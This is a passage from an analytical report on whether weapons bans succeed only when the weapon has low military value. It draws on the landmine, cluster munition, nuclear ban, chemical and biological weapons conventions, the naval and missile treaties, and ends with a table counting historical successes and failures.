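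If campaigners then double the benefit of joining to 10, membership doubles to 100 states, but the share of the weapon's total value that members give up rises fourfold, to four ninths. Late joiners are therefore better evidence of what a ban can achieve than early ones. They are also the most likely to leave if the weapon becomes more valuable, because the benefit of joining exceeded the weapon's value to them by the smallest margin.

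The landmine treaty fits this pattern fairly well. According to Erickson, 122 states signed it in December 1997. Five states have since left. None of them ratified it before 2003, and two, Finland and Poland, waited until 2012.

Petrova (2019), in *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development*, observes that the landmine and cluster munition bans both spread quickly despite opposition from the United States, Russia and China. That was a diplomatic achievement, but the speed is weak evidence that states gave up weapons they valued, because a state with no stockpile can earn praise for joining while losing almost no military capability.

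### Whether persuasion depends on low threats

Materialists, who give threats and military capabilities more weight than ideas, can accept nearly all of this history and still argue that persuasion worked because the 1990s were safe. Several governments, including Sweden's, wanted to ban landmines in the 1970s but could not overcome the superpowers' opposition. The ban came after the Soviet Union collapsed. *Follow up initiatives and challenges*, a teaching unit on disarmament, likewise places the rise of these bans in a period of relative security and American dominance.

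Persuasion then seems to have become less effective as governments grew more worried. Erickson finds that sceptical states were more successful at weakening agreements after 2001, including the cluster munition ban and the 2013 Arms Trade Treaty, which sets humanitarian conditions on arms exports. By March 2025, when Russia's neighbours were starting to leave, Verdirame, Grant and colleagues (2025) were asking in *The Ottawa Treaty and Convention on Cluster Munitions* whether Britain could still safely remain in either treaty. One of them is a retired air marshal, so retired officers can lend their authority to either side.

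The timing fits the materialist argument, but it does not isolate the effect of threat, because the campaigners of the 1970s also had less evidence of harm and far fewer organisations behind them than later campaigners did. Erickson herself thinks the end of the Cold War created a political opening that small states and campaigners still had to use.

Constructivists can add that the calm of the 1990s applied to every weapon, yet states banned only a few, all of them chosen by campaigners. This is a strong point, but it depends on how campaigners choose. Charli Carpenter, whose work Erickson cites, attributes the choice to vetting inside the advocacy networks. If the people doing the vetting prefer campaigns they expect to win, they will tend to pick weapons that armies can do without, and low utility will again be part of the explanation.

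Constructivists also answer that governments have to interpret a threat before they can act on it. Norway and Finland drew opposite conclusions about mines from the same war, although their different borders and arsenals explain some of that. The states that left the treaties also felt obliged to justify themselves. Finland promised not to lay mines in peacetime, and Lithuania said it would buy cluster munitions with safety features. Armies seldom offered such assurances before the campaigns, so the burden of justifying these weapons still falls partly on the governments that want them. But the assurances are easy to keep until there is a war, and what these governments plan to buy is better evidence of what they believe.

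### Where the explanations disagree

The debate usually sets two explanations against each other, but the difference between lowering *b* and raising *h* makes three.

| Observation | Low utility came first | The campaign lowered perceived utility | The campaign made the weapon embarrassing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases before the campaign | Already falling | Continue | Continue |
| War plans during the campaign | Already leave the weapon out | Drop it as officers change their minds | Keep it until ministers forbid it |
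| A sharp rise in threat | Armed forces want it back only if it now does something new | Many officers still doubt its value | Armed forces soon ask for it back |
| A campaign against a weapon armies rely on | Fails | Can succeed | Succeeds only if the embarrassment outweighs the loss |

Finland fits the last column best. If Majamaa is right that Finns overwhelmingly thought their defence depended on mines even as they joined, the campaign had helped make the treaty worth joining without changing their view of the weapon, and that was no longer enough when the threat grew. Britain's M85 also fits the last column, since the prime minister overrode a ministry that still wanted it. France fits the first column. The middle column, which is closest to Petrova's argument, has the least direct support, though this may be partly because war plans are secret and ministers who change their minds seldom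 record why.

Landmine Action's later work is a rough test of the bottom row. After helping to ban cluster munitions, the group campaigned against the use of explosive weapons in general, including ordinary bombs and shells, and called for "increasing the burden of justification" on anyone who used them. Writing in Duck of Minerva (2010), Stephanie Carvin objected that such attacks are usually legal if they are proportionate and militarily necessary, and that regulation would work better than prohibition. The campaign eventually led to a political declaration, which more than 80 states endorsed in Dublin in 2022. The declaration is not legally binding and doesn't ban any weapon, but it commits those states to restrict the use of explosive weapons in towns and cities where civilians are at risk.

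The campaign against explosive weapons used much the same methods as earlier campaigns and had at least as strong evidence of harm, but no army can fight without artillery and bombs. The comparison is imperfect because a ban on nearly all explosives would also have been far harder to define than one on mines. Still, it suggests that campaigners can change the consequences of keeping a weapon more easily than they can persuade armies to give up weapons they depend on. Campaigners have since tried to stigmatise nuclear weapons, which the states that have them value far more than any army valued its mines.

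## Nuclear weapons: a ban that no possessor has joined

Supporters of the nuclear ban copied the landmine campaign's method and hoped that stigma would eventually win over the governments that stayed out. Nine years after 122 states adopted the treaty, no possessor has joined. The second step of the argument from utility relies on the possessors' absence, but military utility may not fully explain it. The treaty also offered possessors very little in return, and a few states have given up nuclear weapons.

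### What possessors think they would lose

A nuclear-armed state hopes to deter an attack by making the likely retaliation outweigh anything the attacker could gain. Nuclear weapons suit this because a handful can destroy several cities, and no defence can reliably stop them all. According to UN News' *UN conference adopts treaty banning nuclear weapons*, the United States, Britain and France said in July 2017 that joining the ban was incompatible with nuclear deterrence, which they credited with keeping the peace in Europe and North Asia for over 70 years.

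The weapons also protect allies. Only three members of NATO have them, but Jens Stoltenberg, then the alliance's secretary general, told a NATO conference in November 2020 that all members benefit. Jiji Press's *Japan Not to Attend N-Arms Ban Treaty Review Conference* (2026) reports that Japan's foreign minister, Toshimitsu Motegi, says his country needs American nuclear protection. If the United States disarmed, it would withdraw its promise of nuclear protection from more than 30 allies, and some of them might then build their own bombs.

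Status is harder to assess, since governments seldom admit to wanting a weapon for that reason. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in the 1990s that France built the bomb more because Charles de Gaulle wanted to restore French greatness than because of the Soviet threat. All five permanent members of the UN Security Council have nuclear weapons, but this is poor evidence that building one earns a country a seat, because the Council dates from 1945, when only the United States had the bomb.

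In the model's terms, *b* (what a state loses by renouncing the weapon) is very large for these states, and a state that disarms alone gets nothing from its rivals in exchange. Stoltenberg called this "a dangerous option" because NATO would be open to pressure and attack from states that were still armed. Sanders-Zakre (2017), in *Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty Adopted*, describes two ways for a possessor to join the treaty. It can destroy its weapons first, or it can join first, take them out of operation immediately and submit a dated plan for their destruction within 60 days. The treaty does little to solve the problem of disarming alone, because neither route depends on what the state's rivals do. Several possessors could agree to join on the same day, but they would have to negotiate that agreement themselves.

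Cheating also matters more with nuclear weapons than with other weapons. A state that had hidden ten nuclear weapons in a disarmed world could threaten any other, whereas hiding a hundred cluster munitions after every other state had destroyed its own would gain it almost nothing. The treaty requires safeguards agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, but it leaves the checking of disarmament to an authority that the parties will designate later. Stoltenberg's complaint that the treaty has no mechanism for verification is therefore slightly too strong, but a possessor would still want to know how the checking worked before it disarmed.

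### Little use in battle, but some use in deterrence

Some critics of nuclear weapons doubt that they are useful. An opinion article in Geopolitical Monitor notes that states have built thousands since 1945 without using them in their many wars, and that Russia has fought in Ukraine with drones, guided weapons and ground troops instead. On this view, the second step of the argument fails because possessors are keeping a weapon of low utility.

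This argument concerns what the weapons would achieve if a state fired them. Military utility also includes deterrence, in which rivals hold back because a state might fire them. Russia's nuclear weapons have not won the war in Ukraine, but fear of nuclear war is one reason NATO governments have sent arms and not troops. Even according to the article, the weapons deter nuclear attack, though a few would be enough. That is a reason for states to reduce their arsenals, but not to eliminate them.

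Whether a mutual ban could work depends partly on what each possessor wants to deter. If a state fears only nuclear attack, it no longer needs its weapons once its rivals have disarmed, as in Schelling's example of people who carry guns because others do. But Pakistan also wants to deter India's larger conventional forces, and North Korea wants to deter those of the United States and South Korea. Both would have reason to keep their nuclear weapons even if every rival gave up its own. A mutual ban might therefore suit the United States, which has the world's strongest conventional forces, better than it would suit Pakistan or North Korea.

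Nobody can measure deterrence directly, since that would mean counting wars that did not happen. Parties to the ban think possessors badly overrate it. Austria's ambassador, Thomas Hajnoczi, argued in 2016 that if nuclear weapons were indispensable to security, more states could feel the need to acquire them. This is a serious warning about proliferation, but it does not show that any particular possessor would be safer without its weapons.

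### How the nuclear-armed states and their allies voted

On 27 October 2016, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted by 123 to 38, with 16 abstentions, to start negotiations on a ban. Reif (2016) reports in *UN Approves Start of Nuclear Ban Talks* that, among the possessors, the United States, Russia, Britain, France and Israel voted against, China, India and Pakistan abstained, and North Korea voted in favour. North Korea then stayed away from the talks, so its vote is weak evidence that it was willing to disarm.

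The reasons for opposing the ban differed more in tone than in content. France, speaking also for Britain and the United States, said the ban would distract from practical steps that states could verify. A Russian official, Vladimir Yermakov, said it could thrust the world into chaos. India said it abstained because it was "not convinced" that the talks could produce the comprehensive disarmament agreement that states had long expected.

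Two of the abstainers, China and India, were more willing to accept a ban on use. Reif (2016), in *Controversial Nuclear Ban Talks to Begin*, reports that in the same session they voted for talks on a treaty against using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. Such a treaty would have let them keep their arsenals, and both already had policies of not using nuclear weapons first.

Nearly every American ally in Europe and Asia voted against the talks. The United States had urged NATO members to vote no and "not to merely abstain", arguing that efforts to delegitimise deterrence conflicted with the alliance's policies. The Netherlands abstained anyway, after pressure from its parliament, and was the only NATO member to take part in the negotiations. Sweden, then outside NATO, voted in favour.

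None of the nine possessors was present when the conference adopted the treaty on 7 July 2017. The vote was 122 to 1, with Singapore abstaining. The Netherlands voted against, objecting that the treaty conflicted with its duties to NATO, that parts of it were impossible to verify, and that it might weaken the older Non-Proliferation Treaty. On the day the treaty opened for signature that September, NATO's members, who decide by consensus, jointly declared that they could not support it, as Chatham House recounts.

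The United States continued to oppose the treaty after the vote. In 2020, as the treaty neared the 50 ratifications it needed to enter into force, the Trump administration wrote to governments that had joined, calling their decision "a strategic error" and urging them to reverse it, according to Euronews (2020).

### Prohibit first, disarm later

Supporters never expected the possessors to join at once. Brazil's ambassador, Antonio de Aguiar Patriota, described a gradual process that would begin with core prohibitions and leave elimination and verification for later. Mexico's Jorge Lomónaco called the ban a major step but "not an end in itself". If that was the plan, the absence of possessors after nine years does not show that it has failed, since opinion took decades to turn against landmines.

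Elayne Whyte Gómez of Costa Rica, who presided over the negotiations, compared the ban with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which also began with few members and later took in all five permanent members of the Security Council. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed that treaty on the day it opened for signature in 1968. China and France joined only in 1992, but the treaty let them keep their weapons.

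The supporters' argument needs some limit, or the possessors' absence from the treaty could never count against it, however long they stayed out. A reasonable test is whether the treaty is changing the things that should change first, such as investment, the politics of allied countries and what possessors say about using the weapons.

There is some evidence that the treaty has influenced investors. In January 2018 ABP, the Dutch public-sector pension fund, said it would sell its investments in makers of nuclear weapons, partly because of changing international attitudes, and campaigners credited the treaty. But governments pay for nuclear weapons out of taxes, so a manufacturer that loses some shareholders can still sell to the government. Spending on nuclear weapons has risen steeply since then.

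The treaty made some early progress among allies, then lost ground. Germany and Norway sent observers to the first two meetings of its parties, in 2022 and 2023, but not to the third in March 2025. Sweden never signed, and joined NATO in 2024. Japan did not observe the 2026 review conference either, because Motegi thought attending would "send the wrong message". *Japan to Skip Nuclear Ban Treaty Review* (Asagiri, 2026) adds that Japan's government is considering an emergency exception to its long-standing rule against letting nuclear weapons into the country. Australia's deputy speaker did attend the conference as an observer, according to the newsletter of the Japanese campaigner Akira Kawasaki.

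Supporters can also cite the November 2022 declaration by G20 leaders that the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons is inadmissible. The G20 includes Russia, China and the United States, and its declaration came five months after the treaty's parties had condemned all nuclear threats. The treaty may have contributed to the wording, but alarm at Russia's threats over Ukraine would explain it just as well. No possessor has given up a weapon or changed its doctrine because of the ban.

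In December 2020 the NATO allies rejected "any attempt to delegitimise nuclear deterrence" and denied that the treaty contributes to law that binds states outside it. Beatrice Fihn and Daniel Högsta of ICAN, the main campaign coalition, had just written that nuclear weapons would now be illegal under international law, like chemical and biological ones (Fihn and Högsta (2020), in *Nuclear prohibition*). For states that have not joined, NATO's reading is more accurate. But its members would probably not have rejected the stigma jointly if they thought it harmless, which suggests that the ban does them slight political damage.

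That burden probably falls unevenly. Campaigners can lobby members of parliament in London and Paris but have little chance of doing so in Pyongyang. A stigma strong enough to lead Britain to disarm might leave Russia's arsenal untouched, which is the outcome NATO says it fears.

No state with nuclear weapons had joined the nuclear ban treaty when its review conference met in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that the parties adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus. They agreed on an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it. In the declaration, they called deterrence a "fallacy" and expressed alarm that states were relying on it more and modernising their arsenals.

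The Arms Control Association, though friendly to the treaty, gave one of the franker assessments of it. In its statement to the conference, *Our Responsibility to Do More to Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026), Libby Flatoff credits the treaty with reinforcing norms against nuclear threats, use and testing, but says it "has not put adequate pressure on the nuclear weapon states". She asks its parties to press the United States, Russia and China for talks on caps and reductions.

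Fewer states have joined the treaty than military utility alone would predict. *Eyes on Europe as treaty banning nuclear weapons enters into force*, which summarises the 2020 edition of the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, reports that the conduct of 42 states conflicted with the treaty. The others could have joined without changing any policy. Since 101 of the world's 197 states have signed or joined, at least 50 more could presumably do so without losing anything militarily. Some may be slow, while others may see little to gain or may not want to annoy the United States.

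### States that gave nuclear weapons up

States that have renounced nuclear weapons provide a better test of whether high military utility prevents renunciation. There are few of them, and they gave up very different things.

| State | What it had | Military utility when it gave this up | What it received |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Six bombs | Much lower than before | An easier end to its isolation |
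| Ukraine | About 1,900 long-range warheads, with launch codes in Moscow | Low at first, possibly high later | Reactor fuel, debt relief, aid and security assurances |
| Kazakhstan | About 1,400 long-range warheads, with launch codes in Moscow | Low at first | Aid, payment for uranium and security assurances |
| Belarus | 81 long-range missiles, with launch codes in Moscow | Low | Aid and security assurances |
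| Sweden | An advanced programme but no bomb | Falling | No formal guarantee |

South Africa's white minority government built its nuclear bombs while it was fighting in Angola against forces that had Soviet arms and Cuban troops. It planned to reveal or test one in an emergency to frighten Western governments into helping. By 1989 Cuba had agreed to withdraw and the Cold War was ending. President F. W. de Klerk then had the bombs dismantled in secret, and the country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. The bombs had become an obstacle to ending the country's isolation. Some historians add that de Klerk's government did not want to leave them to a future government led by the African National Congress. None of South Africa's neighbours had nuclear weapons, so it did not need a rival to disarm too. It gave up its bombs unilaterally after they had lost their usefulness, which fits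 the claim about military utility well.

Ukraine is the hardest case to classify. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine had more nuclear warheads on its soil than Britain, France and China combined, but it could not launch them. Making them a deterrent would have required replacing the control system and learning to maintain the warheads, during an economic collapse and against the wishes of Russia and the United States. Many of the missiles were also built to reach the United States, which made them poorly suited to use against a neighbour.

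John Mearsheimer, an American political scientist, argued in 1993 that Ukraine should keep the nuclear weapons anyway, because nothing else would reliably deter Russia. Ukraine gave them up in exchange for the benefits in the table. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to attack it, but they did not promise to defend it. Russia broke its promise in 2014 by seizing Crimea, and again in 2022 by launching a full-scale invasion.

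No one can know whether a Ukrainian bomb would have prevented the invasion, since Russia might have attacked earlier to stop Ukraine from gaining control of the warheads. Ukraine renounced a potential deterrent because the terms were good enough and keeping it looked likely to have serious drawbacks. Payments and promises add to *h*, the gain from joining, so a state can renounce something of value without first deciding that it is worthless. Because the memorandum failed, the next state will probably ask for more in return.

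Kazakhstan and Belarus had even less prospect of running an arsenal on their own. Kazakhstan had also suffered more than 450 Soviet tests at Semipalatinsk, and a popular movement had forced the test site to close. Kazakhstan and South Africa later joined the ban treaty, but only long after they had got rid of the nuclear weapons on their soil. Belarus has not joined and has agreed to host Russian nuclear weapons again.

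Sweden began nuclear weapons research in 1945, and by the late 1950s it probably could have built a bomb within several years. Its military commanders wanted one. The governing Social Democrats were divided, so the government postponed the decision while research continued. During the 1960s the armed forces themselves lost interest, because a bomb would have taken money from aircraft and other conventional weapons. Swedish planners also came to expect that the United States would not let the Soviet Union overrun their country, although Sweden was officially neutral. This informal protection made a Swedish bomb less valuable, and Sweden had no finished weapon to give up when it signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968.

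None of these states dismantled a working deterrent while facing a nuclear-armed enemy it expected to fight. The cases are therefore consistent with the claim that high military utility keeps states from renouncing a weapon, but they barely test its strong version. Testing that would require a state in the position of Pakistan or Israel to disarm.

### The non-proliferation bargain

The treaty that Sweden signed, the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), has succeeded on a much larger scale than the ban. According to UN News, 191 states have joined it. The NPT recognises only five nuclear powers, the states that had tested a bomb before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept IAEA inspections. In return, they may develop peaceful nuclear energy, and the five promise to negotiate in good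 faith towards disarmament.

More than 180 states have renounced a weapon that its possessors consider extremely useful. Most of them could not have built one, so they gave up little. But West Germany and Japan certainly could have, and several others might have. These states had a further reason to join because the treaty also bound many of their neighbours, making their restraint partly reciprocal.

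The NPT was easier for states to accept than the ban treaty for two reasons. It let the existing possessors keep their weapons, and the states most able to build a bomb could often rely on an ally's instead of building their own. The ban treaty requires possessors to disarm and forbids their allies to rely on nuclear weapons for protection. Countries such as Germany could join the NPT partly because they had this protection, which they would have to give up to join the ban.

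India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Many non-nuclear states think the five nuclear powers recognised by the treaty have not kept their commitment to pursue disarmament, and the expiry in February 2026 of the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals has strengthened that complaint. Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, finds continuing disputes over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses, the three parts of the NPT bargain.

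NATO says the ban could undermine the NPT, while Patriota argued that states joining both would only be "doubling up" on their promise not to acquire the weapons. The timing of the NPT's failed review conferences favours Patriota's view. According to allAfrica, the 2026 conference was the third in a row to end without consensus, but the first failure came in 2015, two years before the ban existed.

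## Useful weapons that states did agree to limit

No nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons, but the United States and Russia (earlier the Soviet Union) limited their arsenals by agreement for about half a century. They have also destroyed nearly 70,000 tonnes of chemical weapons. In the 1920s, the leading naval powers scrapped battleships that their admirals wanted to keep. If there is a counterexample to the strong version of the claim, that bans succeed only when a weapon has low military utility, it is probably among cases like these.

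### Poison gas in two wars

In 1899 governments meeting at The Hague promised not to use shells whose purpose was to spread poison gas. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German soldiers opened 5,730 cylinders and let the wind carry about 170 tons of chlorine towards the French lines. Germany claimed this was legal because it had not fired the gas in shells. Scharre and Lamberth write that the cloud killed or injured 6,000 French troops and opened a gap in the front. Germany failed to exploit it, partly because its soldiers were reluctant to advance into the gas. When the British released chlorine at Loos a few months later, some of it blew back over their trenches.

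Both sides soon switched to gas shells, which depended less on the wind, and had fired 66 million of them by the end of the war. Gas killed an estimated 90,000 people, less than 1 per cent of the war's dead, but it also injured around a million soldiers and forced the rest to fight in masks. Even so, neither side broke the stalemate with it.

Gas was more useful to Iraq in its war with Iran from 1980 to 1988. Its army used mustard gas and nerve agents, at first to stop massed Iranian infantry attacks and later to clear the way for its own. It also gassed artillery positions, as Germany had done in 1918. The War Zone explains that this forces gun crews to stop and decontaminate, or to work slowly in protective suits. In April 1988 Iraq retook the Faw peninsula in under two days with the help of gas, though it also had surprise and far more artillery. Scharre and Lamberth write that both sides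 used gas extensively, but the evidence against Iran is much weaker.

### The stockpiles and their destruction

The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of gas but let states keep it, and the superpowers built up large stocks during the Cold War. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention also bans making and holding chemical weapons. It set up an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), to watch members destroy their stocks. Russia, which inherited the Soviet arsenal, declared about 40,000 tonnes and the United States about 28,000, together more than nine tenths of what all members declared. Both missed the final deadline of 2012, but Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in July 2023.

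The landmine and cluster munition bans achieved nothing comparable because the states with the largest arsenals did not join. Either country may have hidden some gas, but a small stock would not be enough for a large war.

Some members have broken the convention. Syria joined in 2013, weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and its forces later used gas again. Britain blames Russia for a 2018 nerve agent attack on a former spy in Salisbury. In May 2024 the United States accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, against Ukrainian troops. The OPCW later found tear gas in samples from Ukrainian trenches. The convention allows police to use tear gas but forbids armies to use it as a weapon. Ukraine says Russian troops use it to drive soldiers out of dugouts into the open, where shells and drones can kill them.

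Price (2013) argued soon after the Damascus attack that the outcry had strengthened the taboo against gas, and pointed out that both sides in Syria denied using it. The denials suggest that governments find gas shameful, but Syria's later gas attacks show that the taboo did little to restrain Bashar al-Assad's government.

### Whether the ban took away anything useful

acoup.blog's *Collections* (2020), an essay by the military historian Bret Devereaux, argues that strong armies gave up gas because it does not work well for them. His comparison is with high explosive. By his estimate, a mask and suit cost $500 to $600 per soldier and make an enemy's gas almost useless, whereas nothing a soldier can wear will stop a one-ton bomb. An attacker also needs gas by the ton to cause heavy casualties in the open. Modern armies try to win by moving fast, and gas that lingers blocks the ground they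 want to cross.

Gas can be more useful to weak armies, which may have no better weapon and may face enemies without masks. In Syria, Devereaux writes, the alternative to gas was often a barrel packed with explosives and scrap metal. This would explain why most gas attacks since 1918 have come in wars between weak forces.

His best evidence is that the United States and Russia refused to give up mines or cluster munitions but dismantled their gas factories. If moral pressure had been the main reason they gave up gas, it is hard to see why it worked so much better there than for the other two weapons.

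Price and Tannenwald, in *Norms and Deterrence*, reject this explanation. They write that military establishments have often judged gas useful and that the argument over its utility has never ended. They also think gas would have been enormously effective against Japanese soldiers in caves on the Pacific islands, and that the United States did not use it even though Japan could not threaten to retaliate. In their view, hostility to gas between the wars kept armies from adopting it as a normal weapon, so few were ready to use it in 1939.

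They attribute some of the hostility toward gas to luck. After the First World War, chemical companies and gas warfare departments exaggerated the danger of gas to win tariffs and funding, and frightened the public into wanting a ban. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, a panel of experts unanimously recommended treating gas like any other weapon. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed through an absolute ban anyway. The treaty containing the ban never took effect, but its wording became the basis of the 1925 protocol.

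The Pacific example is weaker than it looks. Japan had gas and had used it in China, and American troops had flamethrowers, which also reach into caves. But American planners considered using gas in an invasion of Japan, so they cannot have thought it worthless. Devereaux's account also doesn't easily explain why the United States began making new nerve gas shells in 1987, after a pause of 18 years. An army that spends money on a weapon presumably expects it to be useful.

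The Pentagon mainly expected its gas to deter Soviet use of gas, and that purpose largely disappeared once Russia gave up its own stock. This may be why both superpowers could destroy their stocks without feeling much weaker, and it makes gas an example of reciprocal restraint more than of a useless weapon.

The convention may therefore be a counterexample to the strong version, but the case is ambiguous. By 1993 the Cold War was over, and the two largest possessors had nuclear weapons and increasingly accurate bombs. The taboo probably made a difference because the military case for gas had become fairly weak.

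### Fear of retaliation

In the Second World War, Britain, the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union each had tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas, yet hardly anyone used gas on the battlefield. Britain planned to gas occupied ports if Germany invaded. Scharre and Lamberth think each side held back because it expected the other to reply in kind, and because both had learned in the previous war that gas would not change the result, which nobody had known in 1915.

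The gas attacks that did happen fit this explanation, because the victims could not respond with gas. Italy gassed Ethiopians in 1935–36, Japan used gas in China, and Syria used it against rebels and civilians. Zach Dorfman observes in Carnegie Council's *The Living Legacy of WWI* (2018) that the weaker people were, the more likely a state was to use gas on them.

Price and Tannenwald object that fear of retaliation did not stop the same governments from burning each other's cities or sinking merchant ships, so it cannot explain why they did not use gas on each other. They think the taboo had already made the use of gas a special threshold. That may be right, but a simpler explanation is that governments expected a great deal from bombing and submarines and very little from gas, so the prospect of retaliation outweighed the expected gain only for gas.

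Retaliation in kind also has a drawback as a basis for disarmament, because it works only while states keep the weapon. The 1993 convention had to replace it with inspections and other penalties. The United States fired missiles at Syrian targets after gas attacks in 2017 and 2018, but governments cannot always count on such a response.

### Biological weapons and a convention without inspections

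On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons whatever other countries did. Germs act slowly, depend on the weather and may infect the attacker's own side, so they are poor weapons in battle. But they might have been effective against whole populations. American trials over the Pacific in the 1960s suggested that a few aircraft could spread germs over a very large area.

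Biological weapons had low military utility for the United States because it already had nuclear weapons, which could cause destruction on the same scale. Some of Nixon's advisers also warned that a cheap weapon of mass destruction would mainly help poorer countries catch up.

The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. It bans developing, making and stockpiling the weapons but does not provide for inspections. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

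The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly enlarged its biological weapons programme, which Scharre and Lamberth say continued into the 1990s. Biopreparat ran much of it under cover of civilian medical research, and tens of thousands of people worked on diseases such as anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how big the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted its existence in 1992.

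Nixon's reasoning should also have applied to Soviet leaders, who had nuclear weapons too, but they evidently disagreed with it. Scharre and Lamberth rate the convention as generally successful because few other states are known to have had such programmes. But for its first two decades it failed to restrain the Soviet Union, one of the two states that mattered most.

### Battleships, missile defences and intermediate-range missiles

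In 1922 most admirals thought battleships would decide any war at sea. The Washington Naval Treaty limited Britain and the United States to 525,000 tons of battleships each, Japan to 315,000, and France and Italy to 175,000 each. It also capped the size of each ship and stopped most new construction for ten years. Britain was in debt after the war, Congress did not want to pay for a naval race, and Japan could not have kept up with American shipyards. A race would probably have left the five navies in much the same order at far greater cost. Britain and the United States promised not to fortify most of their bases in the western Pacific, which helped persuade Japan to accept a smaller share.

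In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, five powers limited battleships, which they believed were their most powerful weapon, although aircraft carriers turned out to matter more in the next war. The treaty had no inspections, but a battleship takes years to build and is hard to hide. Competition moved to cruisers, whose numbers the five powers did not limit until 1930, and then only in part. Japan's navy had always resented being allowed fewer battleships than Britain and the United States, and Japan let the limits expire at the end of 1936.

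By the late 1960s both superpowers were building defences against nuclear missiles. A good defence would save cities, but it would also weaken the other side's ability to retaliate. The other side would then build more missiles, because building them cost less than intercepting them. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 therefore allowed each side only two sites with 100 interceptors each, and in 1974 they reduced this to one site each. Both sides used satellites to check that the other was complying.

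Under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the Soviet Union kept its missile defence site around Moscow. The United States closed its only site in 1976, within months of finishing it, so a sceptic can say that it had given up very little. It later became interested in missile defence again, and in 2002 it left the treaty because of the missiles it expected North Korea and Iran to have. Neither North Korea nor Iran was a party to the treaty, and a small defence might stop a small attack.

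The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 went further by banning all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Soviet SS-20 missiles threatened every capital in western Europe, and American Pershing II missiles in West Germany could reach targets in the western Soviet Union within minutes. Both sides gained from removing weapons that left so little time to react. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, and inspectors from each visited the other's bases and factories.

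Among the nuclear treaties, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty comes closest to a real counterexample. The United States and the Soviet Union valued ground-launched intermediate-range missiles enough to deploy hundreds of them, and then gave up the whole class. But they could still launch missiles of the same range from ships and aircraft, so each kept a fairly good substitute. In 2014 the United States formally accused Russia of violating the treaty, and in 2019 it withdrew. Both governments had also complained that China, which was not a party, could build as many of these missiles as it liked.

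### American and Russian nuclear limits in 2026

The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, New START, expired on 5 February 2026. PBS reports that it limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and in February 2023 Russia suspended its participation because of Western support for Ukraine. According to NTI, Russia promised to respect the limits but stopped giving the United States information about its forces.

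In September 2025 President Putin proposed that both sides keep to the limits for another year. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026), President Trump declined and called for talks that would include China. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026) reports that China refuses because it has an estimated 620 warheads, while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000. A treaty that fixed the present proportions would leave China permanently behind, much as the naval ratio left Japan behind.

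The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) noted in February that the United States and Russia had no legally binding limits and no active negotiations. Russia has said that it will keep to the old limits as long as the United States does. On 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

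### Counting successes and failures

Single cases can mislead, so the count below draws on Scharre and Lamberth's list of 44 attempts to control weapons, from ancient Indian laws against poisoned arrows to the cluster munition ban. They rate how well each attempt worked but not the weapon's military value, so this report adds a rating for that.

Nine of the 44 do not fit the question, which leaves 35. Nobody knows how well three ancient rules worked, three agreements only restrict exports, and one general rule against needless injury names no weapon. In the other two, rulers disarmed their own subjects. Japan's shoguns kept guns scarce for about 250 years while they had no serious enemy, whereas Henry VIII of England reversed his restrictions when he went to war with France.

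"Success" means that Scharre and Lamberth call the limit successful, or largely or generally so. "Temporary or partial" covers limits that had mixed results or later collapsed. It includes the caps on American and Russian nuclear weapons, which were still in force when Scharre and Lamberth wrote.

A limit counts as high in value if it took away something that major armed forces could not largely replace by lawful means. The rating concerns what states lost, not the weapon in general. The treaty against nuclear weapons on the seabed therefore counts as low, because submarines do the job better. Twelve limits count as high:

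- the church's ban on crossbows
- the early bans on dropping explosives from the air and on bombing undefended cities
- two attempts to control submarines
- the naval treaties
- the Non-Proliferation Treaty
- the ABM and INF treaties
- the caps on American and Russian nuclear weapons
- the 1990s limits on conventional forces in Europe
- the superpowers' unwritten restraint on anti-satellite weapons

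Gas, mines and cluster munitions, whose value is in dispute, start out as low.

| Rating of the disputed weapons | Value | Success | Temporary or partial | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All low | High | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| All low | Low | 20 | 1 | 2 |
| Gas high | High | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Gas high | Low | 18 | 1 | 1 |
| Gas, mines and cluster munitions high | High | 6 | 6 | 6 |
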